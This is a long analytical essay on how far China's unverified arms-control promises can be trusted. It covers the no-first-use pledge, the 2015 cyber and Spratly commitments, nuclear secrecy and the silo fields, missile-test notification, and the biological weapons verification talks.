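Beijing has repeatedly asked the other nuclear powers to make the same pledge. In January 1994 it sent the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on mutual no first use, but did not publish the text. Only Russia agreed to anything similar. That September, Russia and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, less than a year after Russia had dropped the general no-first-use pledge it inherited from the Soviet Union.

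China tried again in July 2024 with a working paper for the NPT's members, the *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Under its draft terms, each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party, but could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

These terms are weaker than China's own pledge, which protects every country and includes no right of withdrawal. The NPT requires states to give three months' notice before withdrawing, but the Chinese draft has no notice period, so a government could in principle withdraw and launch a nuclear strike on the same day. The draft also has no provision for verification. China offered it only as a basis for discussion, and negotiators could fix both problems. Beijing would also accept a joint political statement, which is a weaker form of commitment.

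"De-targeting" promises are even weaker, because outsiders cannot see which coordinates a missile's computer holds and crews can load new ones quickly. China and Russia declared in September 1994 that they would not aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and China and the United States did the same in June 1998. All five nuclear-weapon states made similar statements in 2000 and 2022.

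### Openness about intentions

In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office argues that "transparency in intentions and policies" currently has the most practical value, and it calls no first use "the most practical measure of transparency". The office says each country should decide what else to reveal in light of its own circumstances. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also warns that "inappropriate transparency" may undermine strategic stability.

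The doctrine fits Gallagher's point that Chinese officials care more about a rival's intentions than about its weapon counts. Rust (2025) suggests in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that an end to Chinese secrecy might be a bad sign, because it could accompany a move away from a defensive posture.

However, a rival that already distrusts China's stated intentions gains little from hearing them again.

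China also does not apply the doctrine to the United States, whose forces it judges by their capabilities rather than their stated purpose. American officials have long said their missile defences are meant for countries such as North Korea, but in the white paper China urges Washington to stop building global defences because of what they could do to other countries' forces. Yet in the same paper it asks readers to accept that its own missile defence programme is purely for self-defence.

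In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, which it had stopped building when it was 85% complete. The visit offered evidence that China showed restraint decades ago, but no information about the forces it is building now.

Tong Zhao, cited in Clarke (2025), thinks Beijing cares so much about a mutual no-first-use pledge because it sees the pledge as a way to get the United States to acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

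### Six decades of consistency

Supporters of the pledge point out that China has never wavered from it in public. A commentator in The Japan Times (2024) reported hearing it in every conversation with Chinese counterparts for at least 20 years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Chinese officers insisted on it when US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld toured their nuclear missile headquarters in 2005.

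China's record of not using nuclear weapons first is almost no evidence that its pledge is sincere, because no country has used them in war since 1945, including those that openly reserve the right to go first. China's refusal to loosen the pledge's wording is slightly better evidence. In 2021 Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, suggested that Beijing should "fine-tune" the policy, but the government reaffirmed it the next month, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China backs 'no first use' nuclear policy*. Sha would have had little reason to propose a change if he had thought the pledge meant nothing.

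Alberque thinks China uses its no-first-use pledge to distract attention from its own conduct. He notes that Beijing announced it alongside its first nuclear test, proposed a treaty in 1994 while it was still testing, and revived the idea in 2024 during its build-up. But China has repeated the pledge so often that some repetitions were bound to coincide with bad publicity, and a government can make a promise for publicity and still keep it. Alberque's comparison with the Soviet Union is also weak, because he supports his claim that the 1982 Soviet pledge did not rule out pre-emptive strikes with a CIA paper from 1973.

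His better argument is that Chinese leaders would probably reconsider the pledge if the state's survival, or their own rule, were at risk. The Pentagon thinks they might consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat in Taiwan seriously threatened the regime, according to The Nation's *China's expanding nuclear arsenal*. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, largely agrees about the extreme case, although she finds that China still follows the policy in its doctrine and operations. She cites a 2004 Chinese military text which suggests that an existential threat might lead China to use nuclear weapons first, or to signal that it was about to, but she cautions that such texts do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

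So far, the pledge has required little sacrifice from China. In 1964 a first strike on either superpower would have been suicidal. Today China probably expects to win a war over Taiwan with conventional forces, as Alberque notes, so it would benefit if the United States gave up the option of using nuclear weapons first. The pledge would become a real sacrifice if China were losing such a war, and Beijing has never been tested in that situation.

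### What China's forces can show

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examines how rivals reacted to no-first-use pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. It concludes that rivals believe such pledges only if relations are already fairly good or if the country making the pledge has no ability to strike first. The second condition can partly substitute for verification, because outsiders can look for features of a nuclear force that make first use difficult.

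For decades China's forces had several of these features. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, is alarmed by China's recent build-up but accepts that its earlier posture appeared consistent with a purely defensive strategy. One important feature was that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so crews would have had to move and fit them before an attack. That would have taken time and given foreign intelligence a chance to notice. A country that plans only to retaliate can accept this delay if enough of its force would survive a first strike.

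Critics point to three new silo fields and to preparations for a faster response. The Pentagon believes that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with long-range missiles to support an "early warning counterstrike" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Under this approach, which is similar to launch on warning, China would detect an incoming strike and fire back before the first warheads exploded (The Tribune). Erickson (2025), summarising the same Pentagon report, says that China can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and raise the alert within three or four minutes. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) notes that Beijing has acknowledged improving its early warning and "rapid response", but has not confirmed that it plans to launch on warning.

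Launch on warning can be consistent with the pledge. If the warning is correct and the incoming missiles are nuclear, the enemy has already used nuclear weapons, even though none has exploded yet. But if the warning is false, or the missiles carry conventional warheads, China would unintentionally break its pledge by using nuclear weapons first. The risk of this depends largely on the checks China requires before launching. Cheng says it is uncertain what those checks will be and how much authority commanders will have.

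| Feature of the force | Why it makes first use harder | What has changed in China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | An attack needs visible preparation | Submarines must leave port with warheads already fitted, and launch on warning leaves no time to fit them |
| Low alert in peacetime | Units need time before they can fire | China claims a "moderate" alert level, but practised a rapid launch in December 2024 |
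| No precise, low-yield weapons | Leaders have no option for a limited strike | The Pentagon considers a new air-launched missile well suited to a low-yield warhead |
| Too few weapons to disarm the enemy | A first strike would bring devastating retaliation | The force is growing, but remains far smaller than the American one |

These changes remove some of the physical obstacles to first use, so outsiders now have to rely more on China's pledge than they did in the 1990s. They do not show that China plans to strike first. Silos and early warning also help a country retaliate, and Cheng thinks they will make China's forces more likely to survive an attack.

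Two defenders of China's record reply in Asia Times that critics who point to a gap between doctrine and operations risk "shifting the goalposts", because public doctrine is the foundation of nuclear policy. This is unconvincing because any government can publish a doctrine, and its operations are the only part of the policy that outsiders have any chance of observing.

### Two promises from 2015

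Xi Jinping made two political pledges outside arms control on 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington. These are easier to compare with later events.

Under the first pledge, according to the White House, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as stealing military and political secrets.

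FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure had contributed. Washington had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was openly considering sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

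The improvement did not last, according to American officials. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and government agencies, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

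Violations are hard to prove partly because the same stolen file can serve both a permitted and a prohibited purpose. A design for an aircraft engine could help the air force, which the pledge allowed, or a state-owned manufacturer, which it did not. Proving a violation requires evidence of why the government wanted the file or who received it. FireEye's count of break-ins could show that hacking had fallen, but not whether the remaining cases broke the agreement.

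The second promise concerned the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China had built artificial islands on reefs that its neighbours also claim. Standing beside President Obama, Xi said the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". By then China was building runways long enough for military aircraft.

In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at CSIS, used satellite images to identify anti-aircraft guns and probable anti-missile defences on all seven of China's outposts in the Spratlys. The US State Department complained in 2020 that China had since added anti-ship missiles, military radar and dozens of fighter hangars. Alberque cites this statement when he says Xi broke his promise.

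China replied that it had installed only necessary defensive facilities, that these did not amount to militarisation, and that the United States was militarising the area with its patrols. Xi had not defined militarisation, and he had stated an intention rather than accepted an obligation. But anti-ship missiles and fighter hangars are plainly military, so anyone who relied on the ordinary meaning of Xi's words was misled, even if China could defend the exact wording.

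### When unverified promises hold

China has most clearly kept its pledge of no first use. A breach would be unmistakable and catastrophic, and keeping the pledge has required China to give up little. China seems to have kept its cyber pledge for a while, when American pressure was strong. In the Spratlys, China could add one installation at a time and call each one defensive, and a strong military position was worth more to it than the trust it lost.

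This pattern fits the cost reading better than the others, although there are too few cases to be conclusive. The bad-faith reading explains the Spratlys well, but not the fall in hacking. The weaker-party reading fits the nuclear promises but does not explain why China would steal trade secrets.

The pledges also differed in how precisely they were worded. The cyber pledge named a forbidden act, so American officials could accuse China of something specific, even though they struggled to prove the motive. Xi's remark about the Spratlys left "militarization" undefined, so China could dispute whether it had broken its word even after satellites had photographed the weapons.

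## Nuclear secrecy and the refusal of three-way limits

China offers its no-first-use pledge in place of figures on its nuclear forces. It has never published how many nuclear warheads it has, how many launchers could carry them, or how much plutonium and enriched uranium it holds for weapons. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum national security requires, but has never said how large that minimum is.

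Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that most other nuclear-armed states have not disclosed the size of their arsenals either. Their team at the Federation of American Scientists produces the most widely used public estimates of nuclear arsenals. They are less sure of their estimates for China than for the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which reveal more.

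### How outsiders count

The researchers use videos of military parades to identify which missiles China has, and satellite images to find where it bases them. Chinese bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which makes new ones easier to recognise. The researchers then assign a likely number of warheads to each type of launcher, and check the result against official statements, other people's research and private conversations with officials.

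China's stock of nuclear material limits how many warheads it can build. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, which might be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

Kristensen and colleagues put China's nuclear arsenal at about 620 warheads in 2026. They could match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, some of which may still be empty. About a quarter of their total therefore depends on claims by American officials, who rarely publish their evidence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) also gives 620, but its estimate is not independent because the same researchers supply its figures.

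The table gives estimates for January 2026. The News, reporting on SIPRI's work, is the source for the American and Russian figures.

| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | About 620 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | Perhaps 34 | More than 1,700 | More than 1,700 |

The United States and Russia each have six or seven times as many warheads as China, but at least 50 times as many ready to use, because China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage. The estimate that China has 34 warheads ready to use comes from Kristensen (2026), who calls it considerably uncertain. It rests partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines may carry armed missiles on patrol. Some press reports put the American and Russian totals above 5,000 warheads each, but those totals appear to include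 retired weapons.

China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly. The Pentagon estimated it in the "low 200s" of warheads in 2020, above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. Some of this increase may reflect better counting, since Wu's figure of 260 for 2015 is higher than the Pentagon's for 2020.

Growth has since slowed. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had 600 warheads, and the estimate a year later was only 20 higher. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding about 95 a year, but it has stopped repeating its 2022 projection of 1,500 by 2035. American forecasts have been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon counted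 that year.

### The silo fields

In March 2020 China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts without announcing them. Researchers outside government, among them Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, identified the fields in 2021 from commercial satellite images. There are 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. At Yumen and Hami they stand about three kilometres apart in an almost perfect triangular grid, which is hard to hide from a satellite. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated, but the government has neither denied building the fields nor properly acknowledged them.

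Outsiders can count China's missile silos but not the missiles inside. The Pentagon says that China has loaded 100 or more. SIPRI says hundreds, according to the trade publication Defence Industry Europe. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though it could have happened between photographs. In the spring of 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They think crews were repairing faulty lids, a defect that American intelligence had blamed on corruption.

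The weaker-party reading can explain part of this silence. An attacker who doesn't know which silos are loaded has to aim at all 320. If only 100 hold missiles, publishing a list of them would let the attacker skip the other 220, so China has a reason to keep the list secret even though everyone can see the silos. But China could acknowledge that the fields exist, or say how many missiles it eventually plans to put there, without revealing which silos are empty.

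### The end of the plutonium reports

China used to voluntarily report its separated civilian plutonium (plutonium extracted from used reactor fuel) to the IAEA, but it has not filed a report since 2017.

China has since built up its capacity to produce plutonium. It is building two large fast-breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, at Xiapu on the south-east coast. The first began running at low power in 2023. China has also finished one civilian reprocessing plant in Gansu province and started two more there. By some estimates, the two reactors could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At the commonly assumed four kilograms or so per warhead, that would be enough for about 80 warheads a year.

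China says its breeder reactors are for civilian use only, and some experts point out that breeders are a very inefficient way to make plutonium for bombs. The Pentagon still thinks China intends to use them for warheads, since China will probably need new plutonium this decade to keep expanding its arsenal.

China's decision to stop reporting its civilian plutonium stock is more informative than its silence about warheads, because it was a change in behaviour. Beijing has always hidden its warhead numbers, so that secrecy is weak evidence of its present intentions. China stopped the plutonium reports before the stock was likely to grow. The figures would have helped rivals estimate how large the arsenal could become, though not locate missiles, and China may want to prevent such estimates. But if the programme is civilian, as China says, resuming the reports would be an easy way to support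 that claim.

### Seven years of American invitations

President Trump began calling for a nuclear treaty among the United States, Russia and China in his first term. In May 2019, after he and Vladimir Putin had discussed the idea by telephone, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said China would not join any three-way nuclear disarmament talks (Europa Liberă Moldova, *China respinge ideea alăturării într-un tratat trilateral de dezarmare nucleară*). Geng said Chinese forces were at the lowest level and could not be compared with those of the other two countries. The United States kept trying to bring China into talks in 2020 but failed.

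The Biden administration sought talks with China alone and asked for less. It wanted more openness about China's nuclear forces and steps to reduce the risk of war. Officials from the two countries met in November 2023 for what Beijing called "consultations", but the talks made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

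China's fear of exposing its forces doesn't explain the suspension well, because Chinese diplomats could have kept attending and declined to answer questions, as they apparently did in 2023. A better explanation is that Washington wanted the meetings more than Beijing did, so Beijing lost little by cancelling them to protest about something it cared about more. This means any future agreement with China could also suffer from disputes unrelated to the weapons it covers.

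Trump returned to the idea of three-way talks in August 2025, saying he thought China would be willing to join. Two days later, China's foreign ministry called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic" (CBS News, *China rules out participating in denuclearization talks with U.S. and Russia*). After New START lapsed in February 2026, the United States and Russia no longer had limits of their own that China could join.

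Trump raised three-way talks again when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials also met quietly that year on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss the alleged nuclear test.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed a declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Nuclear weapons are the last of its four points, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, and take up two sentences. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according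 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, Kang reported. Neither would require China to reveal or give up any weapons.

### Who should cut first

China demands that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm.

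This argument has a good deal of merit. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. A treaty that froze all three countries at today's levels would make China's inferiority permanent. Chinese writers similarly complain that the test ban froze the gap in nuclear testing. Britain and France have also been reluctant to join arms control talks with the larger powers, mainly because their arsenals are smaller. But China's arsenal is now larger than theirs combined, which SIPRI estimated at 290 warheads for France and 225 for Britain in 2024.

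American officials reply that the growth of China's nuclear arsenal undermines the argument. On the day of a Chinese missile test in July 2026, the State Department complained of a "rapid and opaque" build-up and said China was doing the opposite of preventing proliferation. Second-term Trump officials have cited the same build-up as a reason for including China in a successor to New START. China has never said how deep the cuts must be, or promised to stop expanding its arsenal while others make them, so an American president who agreed to cut first would not know how far to cut or how large China's arsenal would be by the end.

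China's smaller arsenal, the basis of its argument, is a good reason to reject equal cuts, but a much weaker reason to reject a ceiling above its present level or to stop reporting civilian plutonium.

Jeffrey Lewis has pointed to one such ceiling, New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers for each side. He thinks China would be unlikely to exceed it even if it loaded every launcher. Published estimates support him. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, and Defence24's *China's sea-cased component and the gaps in Washington's response* counts 72 launch tubes on submarines. The total is 547, which leaves room for about 150 bombers or additional missiles. China could promise to stay below 700 without giving up anything it has built. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that such a promise could become unstable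 without formal verification, but inspecting the launchers would bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman modelled.

There were faint signs in Shenzhen that China's position might be shifting. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has now. If Trump's account is right, Beijing wants much less than parity. However, he was describing a private exchange in an interview, and he didn't say whether Russia would have to cut too or how anyone would check that China had stopped. He later told Reuters that Xi agreed with the concept of limits.

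Xi's published statement also left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association noticed. The omission may be significant, but Xi was hosting the summit and had reason to avoid an argument. One omission does not show that China has dropped a condition it has repeated for years.

### Telling others about missile launches

China does share some information about its missile tests. It and Russia have agreed to notify each other of certain launches in advance. China has rejected calls for similar agreements with other countries, but it voluntarily gave notice of its two recent long-range tests over the Pacific.

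In September 2024 China fired a DF-31B intercontinental missile from Hainan island, its first such test into the Pacific since 1980. It told the United States, France and some other countries beforehand. Kristensen and colleagues were surprised by the advance notice, but note that China did not tell Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. This time China told Japan in advance, along with Australia and New Zealand, according to *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026). China's defence ministry said the notice showed the armed forces' openness, Xinhua reported in *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

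The US State Department complained that China's notice of the launch came only hours ahead and lacked key details, according to *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026). Defence24 reports that nobody had more than two hours' notice. On 11 August, 41 countries at the Conference on Disarmament called for 24 hours' notice of such launches.

China rejected the statement. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said China had given notice as a goodwill gesture and did not belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). The code is a voluntary arrangement under which countries announce missile launches, and it does not bind China. But the United States was also asking China to commit to regular notices, and Li gave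 no military reason for refusing.

China may have chosen not to give a day's warning because it would have given American ships and aircraft more time to get into position to record the missile's flight. The extra secrecy probably helped little in July, though, because a maritime intelligence company had already published images of two Chinese tracking ships in the Pacific. Washington and Moscow also notify each other of launches, even though each can learn from the other's tests.

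China's willingness to make such an agreement with Russia suggests that it objects less to giving notice than to being obliged to give it to the United States. A voluntary notice is a unilateral act on the ladder of commitment, and it lets Beijing decide each time whom to tell, when, and how much.

China also reveals more when it wants to impress. In October Xinhua announced that a submarine from China's newest generation had fired the July missile, in an article marking the anniversary of the Communist army's Long March. According to The Straits Times' *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test fire missile* (2026), analysts had thought an older type fired it. Announcing a better submarine may help deter an enemy without revealing the submarine's location.

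### Would parity change China's answer?

China is unlikely to match the American or Russian stockpile in the next decade. But SIPRI thinks it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either country by about 2030, depending on how it structures its forces. If it did, Beijing could no longer say that its forces were smaller in every respect.

Having equal numbers of nuclear weapons would not settle China's worries about American missile defences and precision weapons. Nor would it make Washington accept mutual vulnerability, which Tong Zhao thinks Beijing wants. China could therefore reach parity and still refuse limits for reasons it has given for years.

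Zhao, as summarised by Semafor, argues that China expanded its nuclear arsenal largely because its leaders thought that appearing weak was encouraging American assertiveness. They also wanted to undermine American confidence in US dominance. If so, the leaders were seeking political respect as well as protection from attack, and may become readier to negotiate once they think they have that respect. But they might equally conclude that the build-up had worked and continue it. Zhao adds that many senior officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, so Chinese specialists' views on what would persuade Beijing to negotiate are an uncertain guide to what its leaders would accept.

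If China is secretive because it is the weaker party, it should be growing more open, because its forces have probably become harder to destroy since 2020. The new silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because China can disperse launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas.

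China's openness has changed much less. It has given notice of two missile tests and agreed to a dialogue with no date set, but it has suspended one set of talks and has not resumed its plutonium reports. Those who attribute China's secrecy to its weaker position can reply that the build-up is unfinished. Many silos may be empty, the lids on some did not work, and Xi has removed the Rocket Force's top commanders in an anti-corruption purge. A government that has just discovered such problems may feel less secure than its silo count suggests, and would not want to reveal them.

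That defence will be harder to maintain if China fills its silos and still refuses to give a day's notice of missile tests, report its civilian plutonium or promise to stay below 700 launchers, since none of these steps would reveal to an attacker where its missiles are.

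## Treaties China proposes: biological verification, fissile material and space weapons

China has refused limits on its own nuclear forces but has spent decades calling for new treaties on other weapons. It wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), an end to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and a ban on weapons in space. None of these treaties exists. The United States has opposed the BWC inspections and the space weapons ban, and Pakistan has held up the treaty on plutonium and uranium.

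A government risks very little by calling for a treaty that it expects someone else to block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty would reduce China's military advantage by 100 units and has a 2% chance of adoption. The expected loss from supporting it is only 2 units, and China gets the diplomatic credit immediately. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss rises to 50 units, and a government that never wanted the treaty has good reason to start finding faults in the text. China's conduct is therefore most informative when a treaty looked likely to pass. Whether China already does voluntarily some of what the treaty would require is also useful evidence.

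### The biological weapons protocol, 1995 to 2001

If the American assessment is right, China was running a biological weapons programme when it joined the BWC in 1984. That would be a serious case of bad faith, but the United States has not published its evidence and China denies ever having had one.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add the verification it lacked. China took part in the detailed drafting. In July 1998, for example, it submitted *Declaration formats*, a nine-page paper on what countries should declare about their biodefence programmes. But by early 2001 the draft contained about 1,400 pairs of brackets marking disputed wording. In March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock with a 210-page compromise text.

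About forty countries welcomed Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the work. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes China's response as perhaps the most critical. China called parts of the text "one-sided" and joined six other countries, including Iran and Pakistan, in asking to return to the old draft. With fewer than 30 working days left, that would have made it very hard to finish on time.

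China's objections covered most of the provisions that would have given the protocol force:

- **Visits.** Under Tóth's text, inspectors would have made randomly selected visits to declared sites, where the host would have decided how much they saw. If another country doubted a declaration, the two sides would have exchanged written explanations and met. The protocol's council could then have ordered a visit, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. China and Iran wanted only consultation and cooperation where the suspected site was undeclared, which is where a cheat would be most likely to work.
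- **Investigations.** An investigation of alleged biological attacks on the accuser's territory would have gone ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. An investigation of a suspicious facility would have needed a majority in favour. The second rule was already weaker than the CWC's, but China was unhappy with the text's decision-making rules.
- **Past programmes.** China wanted declarations to go back to 1925, so that they would cover Japan's wartime germ warfare in China. Tóth chose 1946. On either date, China would have had to declare the programme that Washington alleges, or deny it in a binding declaration.
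- **Exports.** China wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods. Its ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said that controls incompatible with the protocol "should be abolished or amended" once it took effect.

China stood to gain from its proposal on exports, which called for free trade in biological goods among the protocol's members, with a shared control list, certificates from buyers and a procedure for disputing refusals. Italy asked whether the countries behind an earlier version of the dispute procedure would let an international body overturn their own refusal of a dangerous sale. Ward (2004) argues that developing countries and China used the talks to pursue a trade agenda that had little to do with biological weapons. As a judgement on China's sincerity, this is too harsh, because a country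 that opens its laboratories to inspectors may reasonably ask for something in return, and the CWC also gave its members easier trade.

China also insisted that the protocol should take effect only after more than half of the BWC's members had ratified it, including Britain, Russia and the United States. This matches its caution over the CWC and the test ban, where it also avoided being bound before the United States was. The condition would also have let the United States block the protocol by not ratifying it.

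American diplomats said almost nothing in the spring session, and in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol and withdrew from further negotiation. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Biological weapons are unusually hard to inspect for because, as War on the Rocks points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Three British specialists, Pearson, Dando and Sims, called the American decision "a huge mistake" in the title of their critique, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. In December, on the last afternoon of the convention's review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference broke off, the Acronym Institute reported. China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable".

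Because the United States rejected the protocol, China never had to decide whether to accept it. In the last months of the negotiations, China resisted the more intrusive inspections, which suggests that it wanted a weaker protocol than most countries did. It could have been bargaining hard, as it had done over the test ban before signing. But this is the best evidence available, because a treaty still seemed possible at the time.

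### China's support since 2001

China has supported a verification protocol much more strongly since the United States made one unlikely. In 2021 its disarmament ambassador accused Washington of "single-handedly" blocking new talks for 20 years, according to China Daily. SIPRI confirms the basic point, reporting that the United States said it would oppose any new proposal that ignored the technical and political problems of 2001, some of which it thought had worsened.

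In 2024, China told the UN that it had submitted a working paper on biological weapons verification and urged "some countries" not to create obstacles (Shen, 2024, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*). A year later, it called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). Neither speech addresses the questions on which China refused to compromise in 2001, such as whether inspectors could visit undeclared sites. China's State Council Information Office also supports a dedicated international agency for biological arms control. China has kept up its demands on exports too. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a 2016 proposal by China and Pakistan for an export control and cooperation system under the convention.

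The BWC's members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. China has not been the main obstacle there. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the August 2026 meeting, identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, and notes that the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding". In this account, China mainly defends the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct that Chinese and foreign scientists wrote in 2021. It had wanted the group to "endorse" the code and said that "acknowledge" was the weakest wording it could accept.

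By the end of that session the members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, and they scheduled the group's final session for 7 to 11 December. Even complete success would not give anyone the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory, because the draft proposes another group to continue discussing verification. China has therefore shown good behaviour in talks that have so far required little of it.

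China's support for binding biological verification would commit it to more if the United States dropped its opposition. Washington briefly seemed to have done so in September 2025, when President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to seize the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical. American doubts about binding measures in August 2026 make it less likely that China will soon have to decide whether to accept verification itself.

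### What China reveals about its own biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to send each other a yearly report on matters such as high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and biodefence work. China says it has done so every year since 1989, although an older ministry page gives 1988. Only 113 of the 189 members sent a report in 2024, and that was a record, so China does better than many.

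Even complete returns are weak evidence of compliance. A UN official told the working group in August 2025 that they were not designed to show compliance, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65% of that year's returns were open only to other governments. In a poll of officials who handle the returns, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' returns.

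One part of the form is for declaring past offensive programmes. The US State Department has complained in its compliance reports that China has never used it to disclose the programme that the United States alleges. We would expect China's silence whether the programme never existed or China is hiding it. A protocol might not settle this either, since inspectors would struggle to reconstruct what a laboratory did in the 1980s. But visits could partly ease the department's current concern, which is about military research on toxins. China could invite foreign scientists to the institutes involved without waiting for a treaty.

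China's handling of the investigation into the origins of COVID-19 is less direct evidence, because the World Health Organization (WHO) does not inspect weapons programs and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that the virus was not developed as a weapon. The case still shows how Chinese officials respond when foreigners ask for laboratory records that could be very embarrassing.

A WHO team spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, two of them in quarantine, and visited markets, hospitals and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its joint report with Chinese scientists judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then said the team had struggled to get raw data and the laboratory hypothesis needed more work. When the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan that July, China's vice-minister of health, Zeng Yixin, rejected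 the plan and said it showed arrogance towards science. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group said China had still not provided the genetic sequences it wanted from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety in the city's laboratories.

China replies that it has been open. Its officials said that privacy law prevented the team from copying some patient data, and that the WHO should look for the virus's origins in other countries, including the United States. In the 2025 white paper, the government lists the virus's complete genome among the things it shared with the world. It did share the genome, but Zhang Yongzhen, a Shanghai scientist, made the first public release through an Australian colleague on 11 January 2020. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

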